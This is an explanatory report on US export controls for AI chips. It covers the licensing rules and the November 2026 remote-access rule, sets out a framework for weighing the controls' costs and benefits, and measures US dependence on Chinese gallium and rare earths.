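# Assessing export controls on AI chips, including their costs to the country that imposes them

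## What AI chip export controls are and why they can cost the country that imposes them

An export control is a rule that bans selling, sending or giving access to listed goods, technology or services abroad, or requires a licence to do so. Governments have long used such rules for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them for the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and for the machines that make those chips. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers the rules, states in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that they aim to limit China's access to technology it could use to modernise its armed forces.

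Export controls block sales that domestic companies want to make, so they cost the country that imposes them from the first day. The cost may grow later, depending on how the target and third countries respond. Whether the controls are worth the cost depends on how much they slow the target, which is much harder to observe than a cancelled order.

### The chip and the countries behind it

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work in training or running a neural network. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to draw images but which also does this arithmetic well. Nvidia, a Californian company, sells most of them. Analysts count other chips in units of its H100, released in 2022. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, and the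 Blackwell generation followed it.

No country makes Nvidia's AI chips alone. Nvidia designs them largely in the United States, using software mostly from American firms, but it owns no chip factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the processor by printing its circuits onto a silicon wafer, and does much of the packaging that joins the processor and memory. The memory is a separate product called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of fast, stacked chips that feed data to the processor. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and the American company Micron makes the rest of what Nvidia can buy.

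The factories in turn depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the other equipment. China leads in raw materials, refining nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, and producing more germanium than any other country. The processor is mostly silicon, but gallium and germanium go into the power electronics and optical links around it, and rare-earth magnets go into the machines that make it.

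The United States can withhold chip designs, software and some chipmaking tools. It needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate if it wants to cut China off completely, and China can withhold materials of its own.

### Licences, thresholds and lists

BIS keeps a catalogue of controlled goods, each with a classification number, and specifies which destinations require a licence for each number. AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. An exporter applies for a licence, and BIS decides under a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show an unusual reason to grant it. Under a "presumption of approval", it grants the licence unless there is an unusual reason to refuse, and "case-by-case" review presumes neither outcome. Officials can therefore open a closed market by changing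 only the review policy.

Legally, "export" covers more than shipment. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". This can happen during phone calls, training sessions or factory tours, according to SEMI (2026), the chip-manufacturing industry's trade association.

A performance threshold decides which chips need a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

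TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Since late 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also needs a licence if its performance density, which is its TPP divided by its area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. This rule covers small chips that individually fall below 4,800 but that a buyer could combine.

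The US Entity List instead names foreign firms and bodies that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Its obvious gap is that it doesn't cover subsidiaries that aren't listed themselves. In September 2025, BIS closed that gap with an Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed entities. Within weeks, the United States in effect traded away this part of the control. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) reports that the agency suspended the rule until 10 November 2026 after trade negotiations with China, in which Beijing postponed mineral controls of its own.

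### How US rules reach goods made abroad

US export controls apply most easily to goods that Americans make or that ship from the United States. Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so US law covers them through two further doctrines.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product falls under US control if at least 25% of its content is American, or 10% for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how the product was made. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, it covers even an item that has no American parts and never enters the United States, if the item was made using an American design, American design software, or American-designed equipment. The United States therefore has jurisdiction over an H200 that TSMC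 makes in Taiwan and a distributor sells in Singapore.

In December 2024, BIS extended this doctrine further with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which brought HBM under control and claimed jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one American chip. Because BIS presumes that every foreign chipmaking tool contains one, Mondaq concludes that the rule covers virtually all chipmaking equipment in the world. But the rule restricts a narrower set of tools for China as a whole, and most of the rest only for particular factories on the Entity List. Mondaq also notes exemptions for companies from some allied countries.

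The doctrine can apply even to Chinese products. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. BIS also told companies to check with the supplier that the chips had every required authorisation.

### From October 2022 to the H200

The first rules date from 7 October 2022. BIS (2023) describes them as two sets of controls. One covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them and supercomputer uses. The other covers the equipment and activities needed to make advanced chips in China. Under these rules, a chip needed a licence only if it combined high processing power with a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by producing the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with a slower connection but little loss of processing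 power.

BIS responded in October 2023 with rules that took effect on 17 November. They dropped the test of connection speed, added one of performance density, and required licences for many more countries, so that a Chinese buyer could not simply order through a neighbouring country. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the rules as closing loopholes. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates that, since the rules took effect, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but it allowed sales that summer.

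In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide and added a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule placed 18 close partners in the top tier and limited how much computing power most other countries could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule was never enforced.

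The United States then loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and on 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this a rule. BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 meets neither. To qualify, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, an independent laboratory there must test it, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume that goes to American customers. At the same time, the administration placed a 25% tariff on imports of the same class of chip, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Because every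 chip bound for China must pass through an American laboratory, the tariff gives the Treasury a share of the trade. An assessment of the controls has to count that revenue against the lost sales.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

By 2026 Chinese companies could not buy Blackwell chips anywhere, but they could rent computing time on them from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations because nothing is shipped to the user. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, put rented capacity at perhaps a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026).

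BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which binds at once while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. Accounts of the rule's date differ because BIS (2026) dated its press release 15 November, the agency filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

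Its central provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch calculation that this equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, which is consistent with the H100's TPP of 15,800. This is a low threshold, because developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Splitting the capacity between sites does not avoid the requirement, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres that pool their work.

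The licence requirement can also apply after chips are delivered. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if an operator installs chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, that change of use can need a licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, is exempt once the supplier has filed information with BIS.

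Suppliers have to ask a data centre who its customers are and who owns them. Legal commentaries differ on what happens if the data centre refuses to answer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review describes a refusal as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead.

Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, because BIS sees a higher risk there that someone will divert them to China. This takes the number of countries with such a requirement from about 40 to about 45, by the count in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Drawing on the review policies that A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and National Law Review set out, the position in December 2026 is roughly this:

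| Destination or customer | Exemption from the licence requirement | How BIS reviews applications |
|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, H200-class chips and below | None | Case by case |
| China and Macau, stronger chips; other arms-embargoed countries | None | Presumption of denial |
| Other countries on the US national-security and missile-technology lists | None in general | Presumption of approval |
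| United Arab Emirates | Recipients that BIS has approved in advance | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Companies with US headquarters, if the exporter reports monthly | Case by case |
| Data centres anywhere that exceed 12 million TPP for companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Commercial recommender systems | Case by case |

Two other provisions of the rule matter for costs. Factories and packaging firms now need a licence to hand over an AI-class chip, whatever its destination, to any designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that designers in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they already hold approval. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

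BIS also says that an older control always covered chips for a data centre whose main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, was a Chinese company. It advises firms that read the law otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such assertions contestable. WilmerHale also question whether BIS has the authority to regulate computing as a service, since the agency itself had urged Congress to pass a bill granting that power. An assessment of the rule therefore has to allow for the chance that it changes or that a court narrows it.

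### How the cost comes home

Export controls cost the country that imposes them most directly through lost sales. A leading chip is expensive to design but comparatively cheap to produce, so revenue from abroad helps pay for the next design. SIA (2024), the US chip industry's association, makes this argument and reports that overseas markets account for 75% of American chip sales. The association represents the companies that lose the sales, and its figure covers every foreign buyer and every kind of chip. The figure shows that the industry depends on exports in general, but not how losing AI chip sales to China affects research budgets, particularly in years when buyers elsewhere would take every chip that Nvidia can get made.

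The target country can retaliate with restrictions of its own, as China has already done using its position in gallium, germanium and rare earths. Retaliation can harm companies outside the chip trade, since a carmaker that has never sold anything to a Chinese AI laboratory may run short of rare-earth magnets.

A control can also speed up the target country's shift to domestic chips. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia's best chips would have little reason to use a less mature domestic one, so blocking the sale gives Huawei a customer. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, plans to train its next-generation V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, Singh reports. But Singh also reports that other large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to train their mainstream models. It is hard to say how much of the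 shift the controls caused, because Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry well before 2022. The controlling country stands to lose future sales and, with them, the leverage that made the control possible.

Friction with allies is the hardest of these costs to quantify. Partner governments and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the decision to drop it, according to Morrison Foerster. The November 2026 rule places new burdens on five broadly friendly countries, and in BIS's notice the Commerce Department warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion or lower their standing in the export control system. Some governments cooperate regardless. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. But the United States cannot keep the best chipmaking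 tools out of China without the Dutch and the Japanese, and losing goodwill over one rule may make it harder to get help with another.

### Being hurt and staying hurt

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two aspects of one country's dependence on another. *Sensitivity* is how quickly and how badly a change abroad hurts a country before it responds. *Vulnerability* is the harm that remains after the country has adjusted as well as it can.

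Suppose two neighbours take the same train to work and the line closes. On Monday both arrive two hours late, so they are equally sensitive to the closure. By the following week, one is sharing a colleague's car and loses ten minutes a day. The other has no other way to get there and has to change jobs. Only the second neighbour was vulnerable, and an observer could not have known that from Monday's delay. Keohane and Nye's own example was two countries that import the same share of their petroleum, of which only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost.

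The distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability applies to both parties to a chip control. If China stops selling gallium, the jump in price over the next month measures American sensitivity. American vulnerability depends on how much other refiners, recycling and stockpiles can supply, how soon, and at what price. If a Chinese laboratory loses access to Nvidia's chips, the first training run it cancels is a sign of its sensitivity. Its vulnerability depends on how good Huawei's chips become and how many Huawei can make. Keohane and Nye held that vulnerability matters more in bargaining, because a government that expects to adjust can hold out.

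The result of an assessment therefore depends heavily on the period it covers. Figures from the first few months will usually overstate the lasting damage from a shortage of materials, because buyers have barely begun to look for substitutes. They tend to understate the damage from lost research income, because a chip company can keep its laboratories running through a bad year, and the designs it couldn't fund would not have appeared until several years later.

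## Framing the assessment: the decision, the counterfactual and what the law requires

To estimate the cost of an export control, an analyst must first specify which control, what policymakers want it to achieve, what would have happened without it and how many years to count. Much of the public disagreement over the chip controls starts with these choices, before anyone examines trade data.

### The control and its aim

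"The chip controls" refers loosely to four years of separate rules. The November 2026 rule alone has several parts, including the data centre licence and the licences for five more countries. A government can keep one part and drop another, so an assessor who wants to inform that decision has to evaluate each part separately. The rules also affect each other. A ban on selling Blackwell chips to China achieves less if Chinese firms can rent the same chips in Malaysia, so part of the value of the data centre licence is that it protects the older ban.

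Officials have pursued at least three aims. In its notices, BIS stresses keeping the technology out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, went further in September 2022 when he called for "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as chips. The second Trump administration used the controls as leverage in trade talks, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and in August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

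Each aim has to be measured differently. A control meant to deny China a military capability works if China's armed forces get that capability later, even if Chinese chatbots never fall behind. A lead in AI is measured by the gap between the best American and Chinese systems. A control used as a bargaining chip is worth the concession it wins, but the government usually has to give up the control to win one, and the control then stops delaying China. An assessor therefore can't credit the same control with both the full delay and the full concession. Insiders disagree about the aim. The consultant Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, cites a former senior BIS official, Kevin Wolf, who holds that export controls were not designed to maintain American technological dominance.

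### The comparison and the horizon

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the control. The year before the control is often a poor substitute for it. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, while the rules got tighter. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that growth would count as a gain from the controls. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 21% to 13% over the same years, which may mean that Chinese sales would have grown faster without the rules, or only that demand elsewhere grew even faster.

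The choice of policy baseline can even reverse the sign of the effect. Holland & Knight describe the November 2026 rule as replacing a worldwide licence requirement with more targeted ones, so it loosened control compared with the written law. But nobody had enforced the worldwide requirement, and the rule tightened control a good deal compared with what companies were doing. Actual practice is the better baseline here. However, BIS asserts that an older control already covered data centres used mainly by a Chinese company. If BIS is right, some of the cost is due to that control.

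The alternatives to an export control usually include other controls, as well as no control. The Wire China reports that in 2023 the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but the other agencies and the White House overruled it. The useful comparison for that decision was between the threshold Commerce proposed and the stricter one that prevailed, and the relevant cost was the sales that only the stricter one blocked. Triolo sees a similar choice over the H20 and H200, between banning them all, keeping the existing thresholds, and letting the threshold rise as the best chips improve.

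The time horizon matters because costs and benefits appear at different times. Sales fall at once. The rival's delay takes longer to appear, since it still has the chips it bought earlier, and a domestic chip industry takes years to build. An assessor who picks the horizon after seeing the numbers can get almost any answer, so fixing several in advance, say one, five and ten years, is safer.

### The accounting identity

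With these choices made, the assessment is a sum:

Net benefit = V − L − Σ (Δp × D) − E

Each term is a difference from the counterfactual, in constant dollars, with later amounts discounted. The sum covers only the country imposing the controls, so it excludes gains and losses to allies or the Chinese public unless the assessor adds them.

*V*, the value of delaying the rival, is the number of months the control adds before the rival reaches some capability, multiplied by what each month is worth to the controlling country. If the control speeds up the rival's own chip industry, the delay shrinks and may eventually turn negative.

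*L* is the domestic surplus lost on current and future sales. Surplus is what remains after costs, so when an order is cancelled, Nvidia loses the profit rather than the full price, and it loses less if another customer buys the chip. Tariff revenue on licensed sales reduces *L* to the extent that the foreign buyer ends up paying the tariff.

The third term is a sum over possible retaliations. For each one, *Δp* is how much the control changes its probability, and *D* is the damage the retaliation would do to the controlling country over the horizon, after buyers have found what substitutes they can. The sum can also include an ally's refusal to help with some other control. If two mineral bans would stop the same factory, the assessor should count the stoppage only once.

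*E* is the cost of enforcement to the government and of compliance to companies. The government's part is small. BIS's funding grew by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and this funding covers all of the agency's work. Companies' costs are harder to find out, particularly now that chip suppliers have to investigate who uses a foreign data centre.

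### Retaliation that would have come anyway

Suppose a Chinese ban on exports of a mineral would cost the United States $10 billion, and an assessor puts the chance of a ban at 40% once a chip control is in force. The expected cost of a ban is then $4 billion. The full $4 billion counts as a cost of the control only if there would be no chance of a ban without it.

| Chance of a ban without the control | Chance with the control | Change | Cost to charge to the control |
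|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | +40 points | $4 billion |
| 30% | 40% | +10 points | $1 billion |
| 40% | 40% | None | Nothing |
| 50% | 40% | −10 points | −$1 billion, a benefit |

If the other terms of the identity come to $2 billion in the control's favour, the control fails in the top row and passes in all the others. The bottom row looks odd, but it can happen when a control gives a government something to trade away. The 2025 suspension of the Affiliates Rule, in return for a delay to Chinese mineral controls, is probably not an example. China had announced those mineral controls only days after the rule appeared, so the deal may only have restored the earlier odds. Where a control would also make a ban more severe, the assessor has to multiply probability by damage both with and without the control, then take the difference.

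After a ban has happened, the same reasoning gives the share of the damage to blame on the control. In the second row, 30 of the 40 points would have been there without the control. The control's share is (40 − 30) ÷ 40, or a quarter, which is $2.5 billion of the $10 billion. This assumes that the control never prevents a ban that would otherwise have come. China began licensing seven rare earths on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on most of the world. Triolo attributes the licensing to the American technology controls, but much of the blame would have to go to the tariffs.

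### What US law requires

Congress requires part of this analysis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), makes it American policy to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as national security or foreign policy makes necessary. Officials must also keep evaluating the effect on American technological leadership and competitiveness. These provisions don't specify how to assess the effects or how much cost is acceptable.

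The Act is more specific about "emerging and foundational technologies", new or basic technologies that are essential to national security. In identifying them, officials must take into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what the controls may do to its development in the United States;
- how effective the controls are at limiting its spread abroad.

The criteria on foreign development and effectiveness bear on *V*, and the one on American development bears on *L*. None of the criteria covers retaliation. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies all three to AI hardware and finds that controls may bring marginal short-term benefits but could be counterproductive overall. However, the criteria have had little legal effect on the chip rules. BIS issued its December 2024 notice (Federal Register, 2024) under the Act's general powers, not under the procedure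 for emerging technologies.

A separate provision requires a process for judging whether a comparable foreign product is available in sufficient quantity to make a control ineffective. Quantity matters especially for AI chips, because a good Huawei chip does not defeat a control if few customers can get it. Such reviews can change a rule, as when BIS shortened the product list of a 2007 rule on China. For individual licences, the Act requires BIS to refuse an export that would significantly harm the American defence industrial base, but it has no matching test for whether refusing the sale would cause that harm. The Act also forbids any fee in connection with a licence application, which is in tension with the 15% revenue share of August 2025.

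Executive orders direct federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their rules and to choose the option with the largest net benefit. In December 2024, BIS issued a rule that put high-bandwidth memory under control and extended US jurisdiction to many foreign-made chipmaking tools bound for China. The notice repeats the duty to assess costs and benefits, but states that the rule is not a "significant regulatory action", the category that goes to the White House for review. It does estimate the paperwork at about 117 hours, from 75 more licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each and several hundred short notifications and reports. Because the Act exempts such rules from advance notice and comment, BIS did not have to analyse the effect on small businesses, and did not. Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that judicial review is limited because courts defer to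 agencies on national security.

BIS has its own framework, which Kevin Coyne, director of its Office of Technology Evaluation, describes in the presentation *Measuring Effectiveness and the Evidence Act*. It includes reviews before and after a control takes effect, covering foreign availability, the rival's production and market share, American and allied market share, innovation and smuggling. Retaliation is not among the headings. Some of the presentation's evidence also lacks a counterfactual. Coyne shows Chinese imports from Malaysia, in a customs category that includes AI servers, rising from $33.6 million in November 2023 to $405 million in December 2024. He pairs this with press reports of smuggling, but the category also includes other processing units, and Coyne also notes that manufacturers were expanding in Malaysia.

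### Japan's different sum

Japan's foreign trade law lets the government require permission for exports that could threaten international peace and security. In July 2023 the government used this power to add advanced chipmaking tools to its control list for all destinations, without singling out China.

Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that the main motive was to keep China from developing AI for military use, but that Japan was plainly following the United States. He said the government decided it could accept lost profits but not a conflict with Washington. Japan's counterfactual therefore differed from America's, because refusing to join would have risked that conflict. The control could be worth having for Japan even if it hardly delayed China, so an estimate of the net benefit to the United States cannot simply be rescaled for an ally.

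### Can the benefit be priced?

Triolo complains that "no cost benefit analysis was done" for the October 2022 controls, and that their defenders still cannot say what security gains offset the costs. He is a partner in a firm that advises companies on China, but the paperwork count in BIS's own notice two years later partly supports his complaint. The assessments he cites cover only parts of such an analysis. A New York Fed study of April 2024 found significant costs to the American firms that produce the controlled technology, and a November 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warned of lost market share and faster Chinese progress. Neither finding includes an estimate of the value of delaying China's progress.

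Officials did weigh the costs, at least informally. The Wire China describes Biden's staff recognising that the controls could hurt Nvidia and strain alliances, and agencies arguing for months over where to set the threshold. But there is no published numerical comparison of the costs and benefits. Sullivan told the outlet that frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America "should never surrender", and that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". He treats the US lead as something that should not be traded for any amount of sales.

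Months of Chinese delay are hard to price, because no market trades in them and any figure would rest on guesses about wars that may never happen. But officials implicitly value that delay whenever they decide which chips to allow. When the White House refused to allow an A800-class chip in 2023, it judged the extra delay to be worth more than the extra sales, and the 15% deal in 2025 implied a much lower value.

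Break-even analysis, which the White House budget office has long recommended for benefits that are hard to quantify, shows how much a benefit must be worth to justify its cost. If a control costs a total of $6 billion and delays the rival by six months, it pays for itself if each month of delay is worth at least $1 billion. Officials can then debate whether a month is worth that much. Someone who thinks national survival depends on the lead will accept almost any figure, so for that person the only question is whether the control causes any delay.

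### How the date of transformative AI changes the answer

Delaying China's AI is worth most if the delay comes when AI becomes transformative, meaning powerful enough to reshape economies and the military balance. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that the case for the controls depends on whether that happens within two or three years or takes a decade or more. It associates the shorter timeline with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who predicted 2026 or 2027, a period that has already begun. On that timeline, the controls limit China's AI at the decisive time. On the longer timeline, which the paper associates with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, China builds its own chip industry first, and the United States has given up revenue and sped up its rival's independence.

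Some invented numbers show how sharply the answer can turn. Suppose a control sets China back 18 months at first, and the delay then shrinks by three months a year as Chinese chips improve faster than they otherwise would have:

Delay at year T = 18 − 3T months

If transformative AI arrives after two years, China is 12 months behind where it would have been without the control. If it arrives after six years, the control makes no difference, and if it arrives after ten, China is 12 months ahead. An assessor who gives the two-year and ten-year dates equal odds gets an expected delay of zero, and *V* is also zero if every month is worth the same. If the odds are 70% for two years and 30% for ten, the expected delay is 4.8 months. The later date also means more years of lost sales and more time for retaliation.

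The early arrival of transformative AI does not guarantee that a control is worthwhile. If a rule were issued only a few months beforehand, the rival would already hold most of the chips it was going to use, so the delay imposed by a control needs time to build up before it can shrink. Chips also remain valuable after the first transformative system exists, because running such systems for millions of users, or across an army, takes a great deal of computing power. The International Center for Law & Economics bases its case for controls under short timelines on this limit to deployment at scale.

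## Measuring dependence on the rival's inputs

To estimate the damage from retaliation, an assessor first needs to know how much of an input comes from the country the controls target. For gallium, a metal used in radar, lasers and power electronics, published figures for China's share range from 18% to 99%. The figures are all correct, and they differ because they measure different things.

### Import share and net import reliance

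The simplest measure is the rival's share of a country's imports of a good. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), the US Geological Survey's annual data sheet on the metal, lists Canada as the source of 28% of American gallium metal imports in 2021–24, Japan 22%, China 18% and Germany 16%. These shares may understate American dependence on China, because Canada and Germany produced no new gallium in those years, so what they sold came from scrap or from another country.

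The import share can also fall for bad reasons. China supplied 53% of US gallium imports in 2018–21, according to *Germanium and Gallium*, a US International Trade Commission briefing (Blackwood and DeFilippo 2024). After China began restricting gallium exports in 2023, direct US purchases from China fell to zero, according to *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The import share improved partly because China had started to use its leverage.

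Net import reliance compares what a country buys abroad with what it uses:

Net import reliance = (imports − exports) ÷ consumption

US import reliance for gallium is 100%, because nobody has produced new gallium in the United States since 1987. Unlike the import share, this measure accounts for domestic production, but it doesn't show who the suppliers are or whether the material matters. The trade-press article *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* lists 16 materials with a reliance of 100%, including asbestos and mica. Reliance is more useful when combined with the country of origin. The US Geological Survey counts China as a major source for 14 of the 33 critical minerals for which the United States depends most on imports.

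### Concentration of world supply

Metal can change hands several times before it reaches an American buyer, so an assessor also has to look at where the world's supply begins. Economists summarise its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each *s* is one country's share, written as a fraction. A single supplier gives an index of 1, and ten suppliers with equal shares give 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-share suppliers that would produce the same index.

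In 2025 China produced about 900,000 kg of low-purity gallium, Russia 6,000 kg and Japan 3,000 kg, by Schnebele's figures. An assessor can calculate the index for that output and again for American imports:

World output: 0.990² + 0.007² + 0.003² ≈ 0.98

US imports: 0.28² + 0.22² + 0.18² + 0.16² ≈ 0.18

The smaller sources of American imports, which Schnebele groups together, add at most 0.03 to the second figure. Gallium therefore has the equivalent of about five equal suppliers when measured by American customs records, but only one when measured by world output.

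Few minerals have production as concentrated as gallium's. China produced 68% of the world's germanium in 2024, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) figure that CSIS cites. Its share of rare earths is roughly 70% in mining but more than 90% in the final stage of making permanent magnets. These shares reflect China's processing more than its geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) ranks China as the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023, but puts its share of world reserves much lower, at 20% to 52%. Other countries could therefore build their own supply, given enough time and money.

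### Gallium from ore to chip

Gallium is produced only as a by-product, mainly of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium, which refineries can extract with a special resin after dissolving the ore to make alumina. Zinc processing yields a little more. The world's bauxite holds over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years of output at the 2025 rate. China leads gallium production because it became the dominant aluminium producer and the state encouraged its refineries to install the extraction equipment. Cheap Chinese gallium then drove most foreign producers out of business.

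Refiners purify the raw metal, and other firms turn it into compounds such as gallium arsenide and slice those into wafers for chipmakers. The figures from Schnebele and CSIS give a different picture at each stage:

| Stage | China's position |
|---|---|
| Ore | No monopoly; gallium-bearing ore is common |
| Resin for extraction | One Chinese firm makes up to 90% |
| Low-purity metal | 99% of world output |
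| High-purity metal | About 50% |
| Compounds and wafers | Less than 50% |

American chipmakers can choose among many wafer suppliers, but those suppliers mostly start from Chinese metal, so an assessor who looked only at wafers would underestimate the dependence on China. Japanese refiners, for instance, take about 60% of their feedstock from Chinese low-purity gallium and the other 40% from scrap, according to CSIS. If China stopped supplying the raw metal, chipmakers would have that choice of suppliers only as long as stocks and recycling lasted.

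Estimates of US gallium use also depend on the stage of production at which it is counted. American firms reported consuming about 19 tonnes in 2025. CSIS argues that the true figure could be as high as 200 tonnes a year if the gallium in imported wafers, magnets and light-emitting diodes is included. Schnebele's figures, which allow a rough check, show that the country imported 424 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers in 2022 and 110 tonnes in 2025. Gallium makes up about 48% of gallium arsenide by weight, so these wafers held about 204 tonnes of gallium in 2022 and 53 tonnes in 2025. The CSIS figure therefore looks reasonable for 2022 and too high for 2025, but even 53 tonnes is nearly three times the consumption that firms reported.

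### The European Commission's test

Nobody can trace thousands of products this way, so governments screen trade data for the ones that deserve a closer look. The best-known screen comes from the European Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021), which covers about 5,000 products. The Commission calls the European Union (EU) dependent on foreign supply of a product if all three of these indicators exceed their thresholds:

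| Indicator | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | HHI of imports from outside the EU | 0.4 |
| Importance | Imports from outside the EU ÷ all imports, including those from other members | 0.5 |
| Substitutability | Imports from outside the EU ÷ all exports, including those to other members | 1 |

An HHI of 0.4 corresponds to two and a half suppliers of equal size. The third indicator uses exports as a proxy for production capacity, because European production data have too many gaps at this level of detail. The idea is that a region that exports more of a product than it imports could keep some of those exports at home in an emergency.

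About 390 products exceeded all three thresholds. The Commission kept the 137 in sensitive areas such as health, energy and electronics, which made up about 6% of the value of EU imports. China supplied roughly half of that value. The Commission saw little room to switch suppliers for 34 of the 137, because exports from the rest of the world were concentrated, with an HHI above 0.4, and EU export prices differed from import prices by at least 30%, a sign that European firms make a different grade of the good.

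This screen would not flag American gallium imports, because their HHI is about 0.2 and the concentration threshold is 0.4. The Commission keeps that threshold in its comparison with the United States, though it drops the importance indicator, which has no American equivalent. The check on world exports would not catch gallium either, because the Commission runs it only on products it has already flagged.

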